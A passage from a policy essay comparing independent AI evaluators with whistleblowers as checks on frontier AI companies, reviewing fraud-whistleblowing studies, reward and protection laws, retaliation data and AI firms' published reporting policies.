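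Her proposal would also expose a bad choice of evaluator while still letting the company choose. But it depends on the evidence reaching the public, and Anthropic's cuts to METR's report show how easily that can fail. A government inspector who could read the uncut report and confirm that the conclusions followed from it would reduce the problem without revealing the company's secrets to competitors.

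### What inspectors and whistleblowers each find

An inspector can ask for records from many teams, while an employee usually knows one part of the company well. Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive. A whistleblower who reported that number might have badly misled the public about the pace of progress, which METR estimated had only doubled. The two figures measure different things, but METR could compare them because it had both the test scores and the polls. Inspectors can also return to check whether a company has fixed a problem, if their contract allows it, and they don't have to risk their careers to publish.

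But a company decides in advance what a voluntary inspector may examine, and it may leave out the subject that matters most. Whistleblowers aren't bound by those limits. For example, the two OpenAI employees who warned about monitoring knew what executives had told them, which an evaluator who studied only the monitoring software would not have learned. An insider can also reveal that a company gave its inspectors incomplete records or behaved differently while they were there.

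Private interviews would let inspectors learn some of what insiders know. In October, METR proposed that AI developers allow private interviews, prompt publication and openness about the limits on access. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo is more restrictive. Apollo cannot publish information based on conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. If OpenAI will not confirm something that left no written record, an employee who wants the public to learn about it would still have to become a whistleblower.

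## How well whistleblowing works: studies and company policies

Whistleblowers can reveal what an AI company keeps from its inspectors, but only if they come forward and somebody can check what they say. Nearly all the statistics on how often this happens come from cases of financial fraud, because there have been only a handful of cases at AI companies so far.

### How often insiders expose fraud

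Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They started with shareholder lawsuits and dropped those that courts dismissed or companies settled for less than $3m. They then read about 800 news articles on each remaining case to find out who first exposed the fraud. Of the frauds that companies did not reveal themselves, employees exposed 17%, journalists and industry regulators 13% each, auditors 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission 7%.

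The researchers credited only whoever first exposed each scandal. By that rule, credit for Enron goes to the Texas edition of The Wall Street Journal rather than Sherron Watkins, the insider usually called the whistleblower. The true share for employees may be higher than 17%, since some of the journalists probably had unnamed sources inside the companies.

Insiders play a larger role in the cases that fraud investigators report. For *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners surveyed its members about 2,402 cases they had investigated in 143 countries. Tips uncovered 43% of the cases, nearly three times as many as internal audits, the next most common method. Employees sent 55% of the tips, so employee tips uncovered about 24% of all cases. But members chose which cases to submit, and the survey can't include undetected fraud.

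Tips also tend to come late. The typical fraud exposed by a tip had lasted 12 months, compared with six or seven for frauds caught by surveillance or automated monitoring.

### Hotlines inside companies

ACFE found that the median fraud cost $100,000 and lasted 11 months at organisations with a hotline or similar channel, compared with $150,000 and 17 months at those without one. Organisations that set up hotlines are probably better run in other ways too, so the hotlines may not explain the whole difference.

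The largest study of such systems, Stubben and Welch's *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), has the same weakness. It analysed nearly two million reports from staff at more than 1,000 listed American companies. Companies with more reports faced fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. The two professors summarised an earlier draft in *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018). In that draft, companies whose use of their system was higher by one standard deviation (a measure of how much companies typically differ) had 6.9% fewer lawsuits over the next three years and paid 20.4% less in settlements.

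The companies with the most reports did not have the most lawsuits, which suggests that many reports don't simply mean many problems. The professors conclude that managers who hear about problems early can fix them. They also found that companies whose accounts showed signs of manipulated earnings used their internal reporting systems less.

A company with no reports may have no problems, or its staff may be afraid to report them. According to *Whistleblowers are a sign of healthy companies*, published by NAVEX, a firm that sells hotlines, many executive teams said their goal was to receive no reports. They could achieve this by never telling employees that the hotline exists.

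### Rewards and protection

Under the False Claims Act, someone who sues a company for defrauding the US government can receive 15% to 30% of the money recovered. Dyck and colleagues used this law to test whether rewards encourage employees to expose fraud. The government pays for a large part of American health care, so employees in that industry are more likely to qualify for a reward. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, against 14% in other industries. Three of the whistleblowers received $35m, $35m and $70m. The proportion of weak lawsuits was lower in health care than elsewhere, so the prospect of money did not seem to attract many baseless claims.

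Health care differs from other industries in many ways. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, avoid that problem by comparing court districts. They examined more than 5,000 suits filed under the same law between 1994 and 2012. Three appeals court rulings, issued at different times, raised what whistleblowers could expect to earn, but only in the districts those courts cover. Compared with other districts, the affected ones then received 6.9% more suits. The Justice Department investigated the new suits for longer, and a larger share ended in a settlement. If the extra money had mainly attracted bad claims, that share should have fallen.

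Business groups object that rewards tempt staff to go straight to the government. The Institute for Legal Reform's *Proposed Amendments to the False Claims Act* (2020) recommends capping the reward at 10% for anyone who has not first used the company's reporting system. But Dey and colleagues found that larger rewards did not reduce the share of whistleblowers who had reported internally first.

Rewards may also prevent fraud. Chicago Booth's *Do Corporate Whistle-Blower Laws Actually Deter Fraud?* describes research by Heemin Lee on states that passed their own versions of the law between 1987 and 2010. These laws offered rewards for reporting fraud that hurt a state's pension fund. Lee compared companies partly owned by these funds with other companies and concluded that the threat of whistleblowing can deter accounting fraud.

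The evidence for protection without rewards is weaker. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act began protecting employees of listed companies in 2002, the share of frauds exposed by employees fell from 18% to 13%, according to Dyck and colleagues. Much of that fall reflects a rise in the auditors' share from 6% to 24%, which by itself would have cut the employees' share to about 15%. Still, the figures don't suggest that protection brought more employees forward.

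Protection could also encourage false reports. Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2020) tested this in a laboratory experiment, *Whistleblower Protection: Theory and Experimental Evidence*. Participants played managers who could break the rules, employees who could report them, and prosecutors who chose whether to investigate. When employees could get protection just by claiming to believe that a manager had done wrong, they made more true reports and more false ones. The false reports made prosecutors less willing to investigate. Requiring facts for protection reduced the problem. Most real laws fall between these two rules because they require a reasonable belief.

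Whether protecting whistleblowers helps a regulator find more real dangers can depend on how many reports it can investigate. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a regulator receives five reports a year without protection, of which four are true, and 20 with protection, of which 12 are true. If it can investigate all 20, it will find 12 real dangers instead of four. If it has staff for only five investigations and picks reports at random, it will find three on average instead of four.

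### What whistleblowers lose

Dyck and colleagues found 27 frauds exposed by employees, and the names of 17 of those employees became public. Of the 17, 82% said their company had fired them, forced them out or substantially changed their job. Some may have exposed the fraud in revenge for an earlier dismissal, but several said they would not blow the whistle again.

The larger study of False Claims Act suits found less bleak outcomes in the long run. In their lawsuits, more than a third of the employees said the company had fired them, about 16% described harassment, and only 21% reported no retaliation. Companies opened an internal investigation in 6% of cases. These figures rest on the employees' allegations, but Dey and colleagues also followed 89 whistleblowers through their profiles on a professional networking site. On average, these whistleblowers found new work within about a year,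 and for 52% the next job was as good or better. People whose careers collapsed may be less likely to keep such a profile.

The researchers also estimated that whistleblowers earned about $6,500 a year less than similar colleagues, a drop of 8.6%. They based this on the typical income of the neighbourhoods where people lived, so a pay cut would not show up if the person stayed in the same home. The average whistleblower could expect a reward of about $140,000, though some win millions and others nothing.

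Employees who sue over retaliation rarely win. *Unfulfilled Expectations* (Moberly 2007) examined more than 700 decisions from the first three years of Sarbanes-Oxley. Employees won 3.6% of the cases decided at the first stage, a government investigation, and 6.5% of those decided on appeal. Companies may settle the strongest claims before a decision, so these figures probably understate how often employees get something.

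### How much of this applies to AI

Fraud is clearly illegal and leaves records such as invoices, accounts and emails, so an investigator who receives a good tip can usually establish whether it is true. The research on fraud is a reasonable guide to some reports about AI, such as an employee's claim that executives ignored a warning about poor monitoring or that the company published a false test result. Records should exist that confirm or refute these claims too.

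Studies of whistleblowing are a poor guide to cases where an insider makes a prediction. When Jacob Coxon warned that humanity would probably lose control of AI, no document could have shown an investigator whether he was right. He also could not have earned a share of a fine, because he was not reporting a violation that carried one.

Anonymity protects AI staff less well, because few people know about any particular model. Managers would struggle to work out who reported a false invoice that 400 employees could have noticed. But if only six people saw a test result, all six are suspects, and a manager may remember who objected to it in a meeting. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, suggests giving dissenters a representative to argue their case. She designed this for a government project, but a company could copy it. The representative would keep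 the employee's name secret, but managers might still identify the employee from details that only six people knew.

AI staff also have more to lose. Dey and colleagues estimate that a $140,000 reward equals about three years' pay for an ordinary employee. For an Anthropic engineer earning the self-reported median of $557,000, it equals about three months' pay. Daniel Kokotajlo risked OpenAI equity worth roughly 14 times the reward.

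In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) tried to draw lessons for AI from whistleblowers in 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. They recommend that a government office offer whistleblowers rewards, protection, anonymity and advice, and that it have enough staff and money. Thirty cases are too few to show how much each measure would help, and studies of known whistleblowers leave out the people who decided to keep quiet.

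### What AI staff say about their own channels

The AI Whistleblower Initiative has interviewed current and former staff of frontier AI companies. It reports in *Call on AI companies* that many do not know, understand or trust their employer's reporting system. One did not know the procedures well and said "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal.

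These remarks explain why a hotline might go unused, but a few quotations can't show how common such fears are. The initiative also campaigns for stronger whistleblower protection. Its founder argues in Koch (2026), *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, that OpenAI's dismissal of three of its safety researchers exposed the dangers of self-policing.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative has designed a survey that asks AI insiders what they might report, what would stop them and which reporting channels they know. It includes trivia questions that only people in the industry could answer, to keep out impostors. No results appear to be public, so the share of AI staff who trust their reporting channels is still unknown.

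### What the companies have published

In July 2025 the initiative launched a campaign for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. Of the six companies it targeted, only OpenAI had already done so, according to *Call on AI companies*. OpenAI had published its policy after the scandal over its exit agreements. The Information reports that one company, which it does not name, responded with a cease-and-desist letter. Anthropic later improved its whistleblower arrangements, and OpenAI then updated its own policy.

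Google, Meta and Microsoft have company-wide codes of conduct that cover their AI staff and let people report anonymously. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires listed companies to accept anonymous complaints about their accounting, but not about dangerous models. California's SB 53 now requires the largest developers to accept anonymous complaints about dangerous models from some staff.

Companies differ in who receives a report. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, asked them to list the recipients. One company listed only the human resources department and public authorities. Another also included board members, the chief compliance or risk officer, the legal department and an independent third party. The second list is much better for an employee whose complaint concerns senior managers. The institute also asked whether former employees and contractors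 had fewer channels or less protection than current staff. That would be a serious gap, because many of the best-known AI whistleblowers spoke out after they had left.

Who investigates a report matters as much. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticises OpenAI's policy for being too vague about how the company would protect someone who used it, and for sending reports to the legal team, which would also have to defend the company if the employee sued. An employee who suspects the company of breaking the law has good reason to want someone else to investigate, although employers normally rely on their lawyers for this because lawyers know the rules and can keep secrets.

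Staff also need to know whether reports lead to anything. *AI Companies*, by the nonprofit AI Whistleblower Initiative, treats a published policy as the minimum and asks companies to disclose how many reports they receive and resolve. SB 53 requires large developers to show such reports to their directors, but not to the public. Published totals would be easy to misread, since research on hotlines suggests that a high number of reports can be a good sign.

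### What the ratings measure

The AI Whistleblower Initiative rates companies only on whether their policies are public, and says that a published policy may still be ineffective.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria, taken partly from aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, while the median was 18%. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, so impossible standards don't fully explain the low scores. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit.

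Stelling and colleagues gave xAI 75% for encouraging staff to speak up. In 2026, former employees said anonymously that xAI had stopped doing serious safety work. The score and the employees' account could both be accurate, because the study assessed what companies had written, not what they did.

### What whistleblowing costs

Leaked secrets can help a competitor or a hostile government, even when the insider meant only to warn the public. But secrecy can also help spies. If nobody reports security weaknesses like those Leopold Aschenbrenner and William Saunders described at OpenAI, the company may not fix them before a thief finds them.

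Whistleblowing can also damage trust between colleagues. Common Dreams reports that when OpenAI dismissed its three researchers, it accused them of "breaking the trust essential to our work". Researchers who expect a colleague to leak their messages may stop writing down their doubts, leaving managers and investigators with less evidence. But punishing people who speak up also discourages researchers from recording doubts. A trusted internal channel is a better remedy than punishment, because employees whose concerns get a serious answer have less reason to go outside the company.

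Wider protection also costs money. Bommasani and colleagues note that covering contractors and other outsiders may require companies to create additional reporting channels. That expense is small for companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The time senior researchers spend answering mistaken complaints could be a larger expense.

The employees who speak out may also be unrepresentative of their colleagues. Suppose 200 researchers put the chance of an AI disaster at 2% on average, but five put it above 30%. If only those five resign and go public, outsiders will hear only estimates above 30%, even though all five are sincere. Their pressure may work whether or not they are right. Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that companies respond to criticism partly because they fear losing staff.

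Selection also works in the other direction. People who considered the work unacceptable may never have applied for the job, and those with the most equity have the strongest reason to keep quiet. Nobody knows which effect is larger. An outside evaluator could find out by polling all of a company's technical staff anonymously. Anthropic has already polled employees on how much AI speeds up their work, and could let METR ask them how dangerous they think AI is.
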